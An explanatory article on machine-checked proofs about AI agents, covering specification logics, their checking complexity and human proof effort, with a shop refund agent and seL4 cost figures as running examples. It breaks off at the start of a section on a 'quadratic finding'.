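# Machine-checked proofs of what AI agents can do: proof effort and the expressiveness of specifications

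## What a machine-checked claim about an agent says

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system has a stated property. An engineer writes the property in a formal language, in which every sentence has one exact meaning, and a program checks each step of the proof against the rules of a logic. The best-known successes are with conventional software, such as compilers and operating system kernels. Verifying AI agents, programs in which a trained neural network decides which actions to take, is newer and harder. People would most like to prove *capability claims* about them, which are claims that an agent achieves a stated result in every situation of a stated class, or does so with at least a stated probability.

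Some claims about what an agent can do take much more effort to prove than others. Proving that a shop's refund agent never pays out more than $1,000 a day involves only a few lines of arithmetic. Proving that it pays every customer the right amount is harder, because someone must first formally describe the orders, the payment service and the shop's policy, then prove that the agent handles them all correctly. What anyone can prove therefore depends on the *expressiveness* of the specification language, meaning the range of properties it can state, and on *proof effort*, the human time, computation and upkeep that a proof requires.

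### The agent, its harness and its environment

Suppose a customer of that shop writes that a kettle arrived broken. A neural network, the *learned model*, reads the message and picks the next action, which might be to look up the order, ask for a photograph or pay. The network only produces text, so ordinary software around it, the *harness*, turns that text into a call to the order database or the payment tool, returns the result to the network and keeps a running total of the money paid. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩, model and harness. It divides the harness into six parts: an interface for observations, a manager of what the model sees at each step, a control loop, an interface for actions, a store for state and files, and a layer for verification and governance, where the $1,000 limit belongs.

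The database, the payment service and the customer make up the environment. A proof cannot include the real ones, so it uses an *environment model*, a formal description of the world in which the agent is assumed to act. *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents* (Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge, 2003) uses the usual construction, which consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a function that takes the history so far plus the next action and returns the states that may follow. The function returns a set because the same action can have different results. For example, the payment service may confirm or time out. An agent is then a rule that assigns an action to each history, and a *run* is the resulting sequence of alternating states and actions. For agents built on language models, *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) records each tool call with its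 arguments and result, which serves the same purpose as a run.

### The claim as a formula

With these pieces a capability claim takes the form

Γ ⊢ ∀e ∈ E, ∀x ∈ X: run(A, e, x) ⊨ φ

In words, the assumptions Γ imply that, for every environment e in the class E and every input x in the class X, the run of agent A satisfies the specification φ.

| Symbol | Meaning | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
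| A | the agent, learned model plus harness | the shop's model and the software around it |
| X | the inputs that the claim covers | every customer message up to a fixed length |
| E | the environments that the claim covers | every way in which database, payment service and customer may respond |
| φ | the specification, the property to prove | refunds never total more than $1,000 in a day |
| Γ | the assumptions | the payment tool pays the exact sum requested, once, or reports a failure |

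If the learned model picks its words partly at random, one message can lead to many different runs, and the formula covers all of them.

The theorem's value depends largely on how wide E is. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, object on this ground to OSS-Verify, a project of the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem that proves properties of open-source libraries. OSS-Verify takes its specifications from fuzz harnesses, small test programs that feed a library unusual data to try to make it crash, and has an AI agent prove that none of them ever crashes. But a fuzz harness makes a single sequence of calls, so the proof covers only one way of using the library. Lim and colleagues want specifications that model every legal way of calling it. A proof about the refund agent has the same problem if it assumes that payment services always answer at once, because it doesn't cover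 a service that pays, fails to confirm, and receives the same request again.

φ can ask for two rather different things. Laurence and colleagues separate achievement tasks, in which every run must reach a goal state, from maintenance tasks, in which no run may enter a bad one. He and colleagues split success along similar lines: a run is *useful* if the world ends up as the task intended, and *conformant* if every tool call met its conditions and the policies held throughout. Neither implies the other. In their example an airline agent cancels a reservation, as the customer wished, without first checking whether any of the flights has already flown. In the other direction, a refund agent that turns everyone away keeps to its budget perfectly.

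So a claim about ability in the ordinary sense needs φ to include an achievement as well as a limit, but there are few proofs of achievement. Even for safety, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) found no system with formally grounded guarantees for whole tasks in its review of 38 studies of agents built on large language models (LLMs). In a paper published a few months later, He and colleagues enforce conformance on all 207 of their test tasks but measure usefulness by counting successes.

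The assumptions in Γ often come from conflicts between requirements in φ. Suppose φ requires that payments stay within $1,000 a day and that every customer the shop owes money receives the exact amount owed. On a day when the shop owes $1,400, no agent can do both. Whoever writes the claim must either add to Γ the assumption that the shop owes at most $1,000 that day, or weaken φ so that a human handles the amount above the limit. *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2025), an introduction to a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, describes this as a benefit of the method, because a proof fails until every assumption it needs is stated. But a proof can succeed even if φ is not a *faithful specification*, one that says what its author meant.

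Few people expect a neural network to succeed every time, so many claims carry a probability p:

Γ ⊢ ∀e ∈ E, ∀x ∈ X: Pr[run(A, e, x) ⊨ φ] ≥ p

The probability is over the learned model's random choices and chance events in the environment, such as a dropped connection, and is not an average over customers. With p = 0.99, the agent must have at least a 99% chance of handling each message in X correctly, however unusual the message is. Dantas and colleagues list probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a language for such statements, among the languages that can express safety properties.

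In work on secure systems, "capability" often has a second meaning. The paper on the kernel's proof, *seL4*, defines capabilities as "tokens identifying objects and conveying access rights". A program cannot operate on an object without the token for it. The refund harness may well hold such a token for the payment tool, but the token is a permission and has no bearing on whether the agent is good at refunds, so "access token" is the safer name for it.

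### The tools, and what they leave on trust

A *proof assistant* is a program in which someone writes a proof and a small core, the kernel, checks it. Well-known examples are Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. A person, an AI system or a tactic (a small program that fills in proof steps) may search for the proof by any means, as long as the kernel accepts the result. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this arrangement to cryptography. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, adds that users can export a proof and have a separate program check it again.

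Researchers applied proof assistants to agents before they applied language models to them. *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (Jensen, 2022) used Isabelle to verify an agent that follows written rules about its beliefs and goals. Jensen found no earlier work that applied proof assistants to agents. The general framework took about 2,400 lines, and the proof for one simple example program took another 1,100.

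An *automated prover* requires less work from its user but supports a more limited logic. The most common kind, the SMT solver, tries to determine automatically whether a formula of logic and arithmetic can be true. Suppose the refund harness approves a payment when spent + amount ≤ 1000, and then adds the amount to the total. A user can ask the solver for values that pass this test even though the amount alone exceeds 1000. No such values exist among ordinary non-negative integers. But if the harness stores dollars as unsigned 32-bit integers, which wrap around to zero at 4,294,967,296, the solver can find some. For example, with $900 already spent, a refund of $4,294,967,196 brings the computed sum to 800, and the harness approves it.

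In *model checking*, a program visits every state that a model of the system can reach and looks for one that breaks the property. A model that contains only the running total in whole dollars has 1,001 states, which a laptop can check almost instantly. If the model kept a separate total for each customer, the number of states would grow very quickly as customers were added.

All of these tools rely on a *trusted base*, which is everything that has not been proved but must be correct for the proof's conclusion to hold. The original *seL4* proof assumed that the C compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code were correct. Heiser describes a later chain of tools, ending in SMT solvers, that proves the compiled program equivalent to the C code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. Heiser lists three remaining assumptions: the hardware behaves as expected, the specification matches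 what people expect of it, and the proof assistant is correct.

Heiser worries least about the last of these, since Isabelle's core is small and has checked a great many proofs. That seems right, although some risk remains. The July release notes of Lean (2026) describe a kernel bug, since fixed, that allowed a malicious program to get a "proof" of any statement accepted, including false ones. A claim about the refund agent depends on much more than this, because it also relies on the environment model and on the payment tool behaving as Γ specifies.

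### Proof compared with testing

Most of what is known about agents comes from running them and counting failures. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (2010) derives an upper bound on the failure rate for when there are no failures to count. If an agent fails each trial with probability q, it succeeds in n trials in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) ≈ −q, so q ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

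Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support a failure rate below 1%, and supporting a rate below one in a million takes about three million. If one trial of the refund agent costs ten cents, three million trials cost $300,000. A large company could pay that, but a single failure would invalidate the bound, and the company would have to start again with each new version of the learned model.

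The conditions of the rule are a bigger obstacle than the cost of the trials. O'Reilly's *Case Summary* states that the trials must be independent and the probability of failure constant, so the bound holds only for inputs that arrive the way the tested ones did. Suppose a certain phrase makes the agent pay whatever the customer asks, and one honest customer in ten million happens to use it. Three million random trials will miss it about three times in four, and the average failure rate really is below one in a million. But a fraudster who learns the phrase succeeds every time. The agent never does the right thing when a message contains that phrase, so the formula with "for every x" is false for any p above zero, however well the tests went.

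Even carefully chosen tests can still miss bugs. *seL4* gives the example of a program that computes x/y if x < y and y/x otherwise. Two tests, with (4, 2) and (8, 16), execute every line and take every branch, but the program still divides by zero on (0, −1) and (−1, 0). In the kernel, the proof that the C code matched its detailed specification uncovered 160 bugs, and testing, early use and static analysis had found only 16 of these. The ratio is weak evidence about testing in general, because a team that plans to prove its code correct has less reason to test it exhaustively.

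A proof can cover every input because it argues from the structure of the program. For the refund budget, the argument is a short induction. The total starts at zero, which is within the limit. If the total is within the limit before a request, the harness either refuses the request and leaves the total unchanged, or approves it after confirming that the new total is also within the limit. The total therefore stays within $1,000 after any number of requests, whatever the learned model requests. With 32-bit integers, the second step fails because the sum can wrap around, and the engineer discovers this while attempting the proof. Testing with three million realistic requests would probably miss the bug, because they are unlikely to include a refund of four billion dollars.

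Testing still has the advantage that it uses the actual payment service, compiler and hardware, so it can expose a false assumption in Γ that the proof relies on.

### Where a proof can attach

A proof about an agent like this one can cover any of four things. The first is the learned model itself, as a mathematical function from messages to actions. The second is the harness, as in the budget proof above, which holds even if the model cannot tell a broken kettle from a sound one. The third is the combination of the agent's steps. Such a proof assumes a *contract* for each step, which states what must be true before the step and what will be true after it, and shows that steps satisfying their contracts together produce the right result. The payment tool in He and colleagues, for instance, may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number. The fourth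 is each individual result, regardless of how the agent produced it. The refund agent would then deliver every proposed payment with a *certificate*, such as the order record and the applicable clause of the shop's policy, from which a simple checker can confirm the amount before any money moves.

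## What specification languages can express, and what checking costs

Each of these proofs needs a formula φ to prove. For the refund agent, φ could be "the amount is a number" or "no customer can gain by lying", and stronger statements like the second need richer languages. Checking also takes more computation, but the increase is uneven. Specifying what an agent can make happen, rather than just what happens, adds surprisingly little computation, while hiding part of the state from two cooperating agents makes the question *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

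### Properties of a single run

Of the specifications in everyday use, types take the least effort. If the harness declares that the payment tool takes an order number and a whole number of cents, the compiler rejects code that passes a customer's name as the amount. Types can also cover how an agent's steps fit together. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes agent workflows in Lean, and the first layer of its library catches a step that reads a variable no earlier step could have written. These checks don't test whether a payment of $40 is the right amount.

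An *invariant* is a condition that holds in every reachable state, such as staying within the budget. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false logic. In LTL, the budget rule is G(spent ≤ 1000), where G means "always". Other rules concern the sequence of events. For example, the rule that the agent must not pay before it has looked up the order is written ¬pay W lookup, where W means "unless and until". A checker can turn this rule into an invariant by adding to the state one bit that records whether the lookup has happened, which can at most double the number of states.

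Both rules are *safety* properties, which informally means that something bad never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the exact definitions that most later work uses. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property P as a set of runs. P is a safety property if

∀σ: σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

where σᵢ is the first i states of the run σ and β is any infinite continuation. In words, every run that breaks P has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Once the agent has paid out $1,001 in a day, nothing it does later brings the run back into P. Since there is always such a moment, a monitor can in principle notice the violation when it happens.

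P is a *liveness* property if

∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P

where α is any finite beginning. However badly things have gone so far, the run can still turn out well. "The agent eventually refunds every valid request", or G(valid → F refunded) with F for "eventually", is a liveness property, because even after a year of silence the agent could still pay tomorrow. For the same reason, no finite log ever refutes it. A shop would probably prefer "within five days". The deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, since a payment on the sixth day comes too late whatever happens next.

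Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, if P is "the agent pays this claim exactly once", their construction starts with the smallest safety property that contains P. This consists of the runs that could still satisfy P after any finite number of steps, which are the runs with at most one payment. Combining P with all the runs outside that safety property, which have two or more payments, gives the liveness property "at least one payment". A run that satisfies both the safety property and the liveness property has exactly one payment.

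Proving the safety half requires an invariant, as in the induction for the budget. Proving the liveness half requires a quantity that cannot decrease forever, such as the number of claims ahead in the queue plus the steps left for this one, and a proof that every step lowers it. This argument fails if the payment service may time out forever, so a liveness proof about an agent nearly always needs an assumption in Γ about the environment.

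A specification of *full functional correctness* determines the result completely, and it is easy to write a weaker one without noticing. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on microkerneldude's operating-systems blog, gives the example of sorting a list of integers. If the specification only requires the output to have the same length as the input and be in increasing order, a function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies it. If the specification also requires every number in the output to occur in the input, it still allows [0, 0, 1] as the answer to [1, 0, 1]. It must also require each number to occur as many times in the output as in the input.

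A specification for the refund agent can go wrong in the same way. Suppose it requires as many payments as there are valid claims, and requires each payment to match the payee and amount of some valid claim. If the shop owes Ana and Ben $40 each, an agent that pays Ana twice and Ben nothing satisfies it. A correct specification pairs every valid claim with exactly one payment and allows no other payments. Wang and colleagues object that temporal logic cannot model properties that depend on data in this way. They are right about the usual temporal logics, whose formulas combine a fixed list of true-or-false facts, whereas the amount owed depends on prices, dates and policy clauses.

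### Properties that compare runs

Suppose the shop promises that one customer's data never affects another's refund. If Ben receives $30 instead of $40, no one can tell from that day's log whether Ana's data affected his refund. Someone would have to rerun the day with different data for Ana and compare the results. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the name *hyperproperty* for such requirements. A property is a set of runs, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all the system's runs is one of the hyperproperty's members. A limit on the average waiting time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

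Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extended LTL with variables that stand for runs. In their logic, HyperLTL, the promise to Ben has the form

∀π ∀π′: (π =ᵢₙ π′) → (π =ₒᵤₜ π′)

where =ᵢₙ means that the two runs agree on every input except Ana's data, and =ₒᵤₜ means that they agree on Ben's refunds.

This formula conflicts with the budget. If Ana claims $900 in the morning, Ben's $200 claim has to wait, but without Ana's claim the agent would have paid Ben at once. So no agent that shares one limit among all customers, and pays whenever the limit allows, can satisfy the formula. Clarkson and colleagues treat a similar case, a password checker that must reveal whether a password is right, by adding the permitted leak to the condition on the left. For the shop, this means comparing only runs that also agree on the remaining budget.

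The formula can also be false when nothing has leaked, because the learned model samples its words at random and two runs with identical inputs can give Ben different refunds. A weaker requirement, *generalized noninterference*, allows for this randomness. For any two runs π and π′, there must be a third that combines Ana's data from π with everything Ben sees in π′. Ben then cannot use what he sees to rule out any possible value of Ana's data, though he may still learn that some values are more likely than others.

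The weaker requirement can also stop holding when an engineer removes some of a system's behavior, which never happens with a property of single runs. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Without the first two options, the program always outputs the secret. An engineer who proves generalized noninterference for a model that samples its words, and then switches off the sampling, therefore has to prove it again, whereas the formula with two universal quantifiers still holds after such a change.

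It also takes much less computation to check. Clarkson and Schneider proved that if k runs are enough to demonstrate any violation, the hyperproperty reduces to a safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. Two copies of the 1,001-state budget model have about a million states together. Formulas that alternate between "for all" and "there exists", as generalized noninterference does, can be much harder to check. For the related logic HyperCTL, *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) gives the complexity of the general problem as *non-elementary*, which means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds it. *HyperLTL Satisfiability is Σ₁¹-complete* (2021) proves that it is undecidable whether any set of runs can satisfy a given HyperLTL formula, so no tool will find every conflict like the one between Ben's privacy and the budget.

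### Probabilities

A probability bound also concerns all runs together, since a single failure doesn't refute "at least 99%". In PCTL, the requirement that a refund eventually happens with probability at least 99% is written P≥0.99[F refunded], and checking it requires a model that gives the probability of each random outcome. Suppose each payment attempt fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of two attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. If the agent retries without limit, the probability x of an eventual refund satisfies x = 0.9 + 0.1x, so x = 1.

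Some choices, such as what the customer writes, have no known probability. The checker assumes the worst case for the agent in these choices, which turns the equations into an optimization problem solvable in time polynomial in the size of the model. Obtaining the probabilities the model does need is harder than solving this problem, because a claim that covers every message needs a bound on how often the learned model misinterprets each one.

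### What an agent can bring about

An LTL formula describes a single run, and a system satisfies it if all its runs do. Computation tree logic (CTL) puts a quantifier over runs before each temporal operator, so ∀F refunded means every run reaches a refund and ∃F refunded means at least one does. CTL* allows any combination of the two styles. For a model with m transitions and a formula of length ℓ, checking CTL takes time proportional to m·ℓ. Checking LTL or CTL* is PSPACE-complete, and the known algorithms take time exponential in ℓ. Since formulas are usually short, the size of the model tends to matter more. Tracking separate totals for ten customers, each between 0 and 1,000 dollars, already gives about 10³⁰ states.

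Neither of CTL's quantifiers suits a claim about what an agent can bring about. ∃F refunded is true if the agent, customer and payment service could together produce a refund, and ∀F refunded is true only if the refund arrives whatever the agent does. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced an operator for strategies. Models of its logic, ATL, are games in which each player picks a move in each state and the combination of moves determines the next state. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true in a state if the players in the group A have strategies (rules that choose each move from the history so far) that ensure the run satisfies ψ, whatever the other players do.

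A small game shows how a checker evaluates such a formula. The refund agent plays against a payment service that may time out once, before or after the money moves.

| State | Who moves | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| open | agent | send payment → sent; refuse → short |
| sent | payment service | confirm → done; time out before paying → unpaid; time out after paying → paid |
| unpaid | agent | resend → done; close the case → short |
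| paid | agent | resend → double; close the case → done |
| done, short, double | nobody | the game stays where it is |

The customer has received the money exactly once in "done", never in "short", and twice in "double". The question is whether ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F done is true in "open".

The checker works backwards from the goal. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby (2008), in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, use the term *controllable predecessors* for the states from which a group can force the next state into a given set Z. In a game with turns, like this one, a state where the agent moves belongs to them if at least one move leads into Z, and a state where the service moves belongs to them if every move does. The checker starts with the goal and adds controllable predecessors until nothing changes:

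- Z₀ = {done}
- Z₁ = {done, unpaid, paid}, because the agent can resend in "unpaid" and close the case in "paid"
- Z₂ = {done, unpaid, paid, sent}, because all three moves of the service now lead into the set
- Z₃ = {done, unpaid, paid, sent, open}, because the agent can send the payment
- Z₄ = Z₃, because no move leads out of "short" or "double"

The result is a *fixed point*, a set that another round leaves unchanged. It contains "open", so the agent can force a correct refund from there, but ∀F done is false in that state because the agent could refuse. The rounds also yield the winning strategy. For ATL's goals, the strategy can always depend on the current state alone, so a harness could store it as a lookup table from states to moves.

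A true ATL formula means only that some agent with these moves could succeed. The shop's learned model may well still close the case in "unpaid". To rule this out, one has to hold the agent's moves fixed and check ∀F done over everything the service may do. A false formula is arguably more useful, because then no amount of training will help and the shop has to change the tools.

Suppose the service can time out on every attempt, so that resending in "unpaid" leads back to "sent". The computation then stops at {done, paid}, and the agent can no longer force a refund from "open". A *strong fairness* assumption, that a service which receives requests again and again will confirm again and again, restores the result. In general, checking ATL with such assumptions is PSPACE-complete.

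Without them, checking ATL takes no longer than checking CTL, with time proportional to m·ℓ. Laroussinie and colleagues point out that this time bound requires the model to list every transition. With 30 players who have two moves each, the list for a single state has 2³⁰ entries, or about a billion. A compact description avoids the list, but the checker then has to solve many problems of the form "is there a choice of X such that, for every Y, this formula is true?", which are probably harder than the problems in NP.

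### When the agent cannot see the whole state

The winning strategy in the small game depends on information that a real agent would lack. After a timeout, the agent knows only that no answer came. It can't tell "unpaid" from "paid", so its strategy must prescribe the same move in both. Resending pays twice if the state is "paid", and closing the case leaves the customer with nothing if it is "unpaid", so ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F done is now false. Avoiding a double payment is easier than reaching "done", because the agent can ensure G ¬double by never resending. A common remedy is a payment service that recognizes a repeated request by its number and doesn't pay again. Resending then leads to "done" from either state.

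An agent has "imperfect information" if some states look alike to it, and "perfect recall" if it may use everything it has observed since the start. For a single such agent, a checker can always find the answer, but the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so the time can grow exponentially with the size of the model. For a group of such agents that cooperate, Alur and colleagues reported that the problem is undecidable, based on an unpublished proof. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) gave a full proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

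The proof converts any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a three-player game in which players 1 and 2 try to keep a condition called "ok" true forever. Each branch of the tree of possible histories represents a cell of the machine's tape or a separator between cells. Player 1 cannot tell some neighboring branches apart, player 2 cannot tell others apart, and each must make the same move in branches they cannot distinguish. The rules make "ok" false as soon as a move fails to match the machine's next step. The two players can therefore keep "ok" true only by jointly carrying out the machine's computation, and they can do this forever if and only if the machine never halts. An algorithm that decides whether they can, which is written ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ok, would thus solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

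The result needs only two cooperating players and a plain safety goal, so it covers ordinary designs. A refund agent that reads customers' messages and a warehouse agent that inspects returned goods form such a group if each sees things the other doesn't. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) showed in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* that the problem becomes decidable when observations are hierarchical, meaning that of any two agents, one sees everything the other sees. The shop could meet this condition by giving the refund agent access to the whole warehouse record. Limiting the agents' memory also helps. According to *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013), checking agents with bounded memory is in the same complexity class as checking agents with none. Agents built on language models do have bounded memory, but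 the bound is so large that this result helps little in practice.

### One strategy for several goals

Joining two capability claims in ATL does not guarantee that one strategy achieves both. The formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F done ∧ ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩G ¬double is true even if the agent needs one strategy to pay the customer and a different one, such as refusing everybody, to avoid paying twice. ATL* allows both goals under a single ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ operator, which requires one strategy to achieve both. It also allows the goal to include an assumption about the environment. For example, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩(GF answer → G(valid → F refunded)) means the agent can ensure that, if the payment service keeps answering, every valid request eventually leads to a refund.

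Alur and colleagues proved that checking ATL* is complete for doubly exponential time. For a model of size m and a formula of length ℓ, their algorithm takes time on the order of m raised to a power that grows exponentially with ℓ. If that power were exactly 2^ℓ, checking a formula of length 5 would take time on the order of m³². For formulas of bounded length, the time is still polynomial in m, so checking short formulas over small models remains feasible.

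*Strategy Logic* treats strategies as objects that a formula can name and reuse. Its formulas can therefore compare two outcomes of the same strategy, which is needed to express that the agent has a strategy against which no customer does better by lying than by telling the truth. The complexity of checking is non-elementary in the size of the formula.

| Language | Example for the refund agent | Cost of checking a finite model |
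|---|---|---|
| CTL | a refund always remains possible | proportional to m·ℓ |
| LTL, CTL* | every valid request eventually leads to a refund | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL | the agent can force a correct refund | proportional to m·ℓ if the model lists all transitions |
| ATL, one agent with a partial view | the same, when timeouts look alike | EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL, cooperating agents with partial views and perfect recall | refund agent and warehouse agent together never overpay | undecidable |
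| ATL* | one strategy both pays and never pays twice | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Strategy Logic | no customer gains by lying | non-elementary |

### Data without a fixed bound

All these computing requirements are for finite models, but lists of orders and histories of messages can grow without limit. For such data, an engineer must choose between logics in which a machine can search for a proof by itself and logics in which someone must supply the idea of the proof.

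To prove that no payment exceeds the price of its order, an automated prover searches for one that does. This replaces "for every payment" with a single unknown payment, leaving a formula about sums and comparisons. SMT solvers can always decide such formulas if the arithmetic is linear. A restocking fee that multiplies an unknown percentage by an unknown price removes that guarantee, because no algorithm can decide all formulas that multiply unknown integers.

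"For every" is harder to handle in an assumption, because the solver has to choose which cases to apply it to. There may be infinitely many cases if the formula contains a function such as "the next claim after c". Some fragments of first-order logic rule this out. If a formula has no functions and each "there exists" comes before any "for every", the solver only has to try the finitely many objects named in the formula. "No order has two refunds" is in this fragment. In full first-order logic, a systematic search eventually finds a proof of every valid formula, but it may run forever on an invalid one.

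Higher-order logic also quantifies over functions and properties, as in "whatever refund policy the shop adopts, the agent pays what the policy prescribes". Clarkson and Schneider note that even second-order logic, one step above first-order, has no complete set of axioms and rules that a program could use, so a search for a proof may fail even when the formula is valid. Lean is based on dependent types, which are types that can mention values. An engineer can declare the type of lists of payments whose sum is at most 1,000, and a program that returns such a list must come with a proof that the sum is within that limit.

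Proofs of this kind usually need induction, which often fails for the statement one cares about but succeeds for a more general one that somebody has to think of. For example, to prove that a loop starting from zero adds up a list correctly, one proves it for a loop starting from any number. Wang and colleagues chose Lean partly because SMT-based checks of agents struggle with higher-order reasoning. Microkerneldude likewise says that automated provers take relatively little effort when they work but are very limited in the specifications they can handle. Much of a refund agent's specification doesn't need such strong methods, though, so it seems sensible to let a solver check the budget and save guided proof for the policy.

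### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can verify programs in general, let alone AI agents. According to the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the function that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For any program Q, we can build a refund agent that runs Q and, if Q halts, pays out $1,001. This agent breaks the budget exactly if Q halts, so an algorithm that could decide for every agent whether it stays within budget would solve the halting problem.

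The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program has the property, and it doesn't apply to finite models or to tools that may return "unknown". Engineers can also choose programs that are easy to prove correct. For example, if the agent that runs Q has to pay through a harness that blocks any payment that would exceed the limit, the agent stays within the budget whether or not Q halts.

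For any sound proof system, there are still agents that keep to their budget even though the system cannot prove it, but nobody has to deploy them. If there were no such agents, one could decide whether any given agent keeps to its budget by searching for a proof while running the agent to look for a violation, since one of the two searches would always end.

The theorem does not apply to a single call to a learned model, because the network does a bounded amount of arithmetic on a message of bounded length. The problem is therefore decidable in principle by trying every message, but a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ messages of 1,000 pieces, which is too many to try.

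## How human proof effort grows with the specification

Model checking mainly takes computer time. When a specification needs a proof assistant, someone has to write the proof, which mainly took specialists' time before AI systems could do it. The best records of that effort come from seL4, the operating-system kernel described earlier, because its developers kept every version of the proof and published several studies of their own work.

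### The price of seL4

When the team finished the first proof in 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and left out the start-up code, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel.

In Klein (2009), an abstract specification of 4,900 lines defines what every system call does, and an executable specification of 13,000 lines adds the data structures and algorithms. Two *refinement* proofs connect these specifications to the C code. Each shows that the more detailed version does only what the less detailed one allows. The proof from the abstract to the executable specification took 110,000 lines of Isabelle, and the proof from the executable specification to the C code took 55,000.

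In the larger proof, comparing the two specifications took about 20% of the effort. The other 80% went into proving more than 150 invariants. One invariant is that if an access token for answering a thread's message exists anywhere in memory, that thread is waiting for a reply. Every kernel operation has to preserve this invariant, even operations that have nothing to do with messages.

People quote the cost of all this as anything from 11 to 25 person-years, depending on what they count.

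| Person-years | What the figure includes |
|---|---|
| 11 | the two refinement proofs, at 8 and 3 person-years |
| 12 | probably the same, plus half a person-year for writing the specifications |
| 20 | all of that, plus about 9 for proof tools and libraries |
| 25 | everything, including the design and programming of the kernel |

*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025) gives the figure of 12 person-years without a breakdown, and the figure of 25 is an early round number from Trustworthy Systems. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account, with a total of 22.7 person-years, including 2.2 for designing and programming the kernel. For estimating another project, 11 person-years seems the right starting point if suitable tools exist, and 20 if they don't. Klein's team expected a similar new kernel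 to need 6 person-years of proof, plus 2 for the kernel itself.

The work took 22.7 person-years and cost $362 per line of code. Certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, costs about $1,000 per line by an industry rule of thumb, and it gives less assurance. But most software never goes through such certification, and Klein, Andronick and colleagues estimate in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that verification costs about five times as much as good conventional engineering.

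After finishing the refinement proofs, the team could prove security properties of the short abstract specification and transfer them to the C code. Proving integrity, which means that no program changes data without permission, took 7.4 person-months, and proving confidentiality took 40.7. Like generalized noninterference, confidentiality can stop holding when a more detailed version removes behavior, so the team rewrote the specification to allow only one behavior in each situation and repaired the earlier proofs to match. This took 18.5 of the 40.7 person-months. Even so, the total was much less than the 20 or more person-years the team estimated it would have taken to prove confidentiality directly on the C code.

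### Why proof-to-code ratios mislead

Papers on verified systems often report how many lines of proof each line of code required. Heiser, who writes the microkerneldude blog, objected to one such comparison and collected the full code and proof sizes behind it. The comparison covered seL4, the kernel CertiKOS, the hypervisor SeKVM (a program that runs virtual machines) and Ironclad, a set of secure server applications. People wrote the proofs for the first three in proof assistants. Ironclad uses Dafny, a language whose verifier passes most of the work to an SMT solver.

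| System | Tool | Lines of code | Lines of specification | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | Proof per line of specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Isabelle | 8,500 | 4,900 | 165,000 | 19 | 34 |
| CertiKOS | Rocq | 6,500 | 1,400 | 95,000 | 15 | 68 |
| SeKVM | Rocq | 3,800 | 1,700 | 24,000 | 6.4 | 14 |
| Ironclad | Dafny | 7,000 | 3,500 | 33,000 | 4.8 | 9.5 |

A fuller specification needs more proof even if the code stays the same. The seL4 specification is almost three times as long as SeKVM's, which may explain why SeKVM's developers appear three times as efficient when judged by the code ratio.

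Heiser illustrates this with the sorting function from the previous section. Suppose the code is insertion sort, which inserts the numbers one at a time into a sorted list.

- If the specification only requires an ordered list of the right length, the proof needs a lemma that inserting a number into an ordered list leaves the list ordered and makes it one longer.
- If every number in the output must also occur in the input, the proof needs another lemma, that insertion adds nothing except the given number.
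- If every number must occur equally often in both, the proof has to track counts. Inserting a number must raise its own count by one and leave all other counts unchanged.

If these proofs took 30, 45 and 75 lines for ten lines of code, the ratio of proof to code would rise from 3 to 7.5 without anyone working less efficiently. The ratio can also change while the specification stays the same, because every correct sorting algorithm satisfies the third specification and some algorithms need much more code than others. So if a company advertises a refund harness with ten lines of proof per line of code, customers can't tell from that ratio whether the proof covers the correct amounts or just the budget.

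### The quadratic finding

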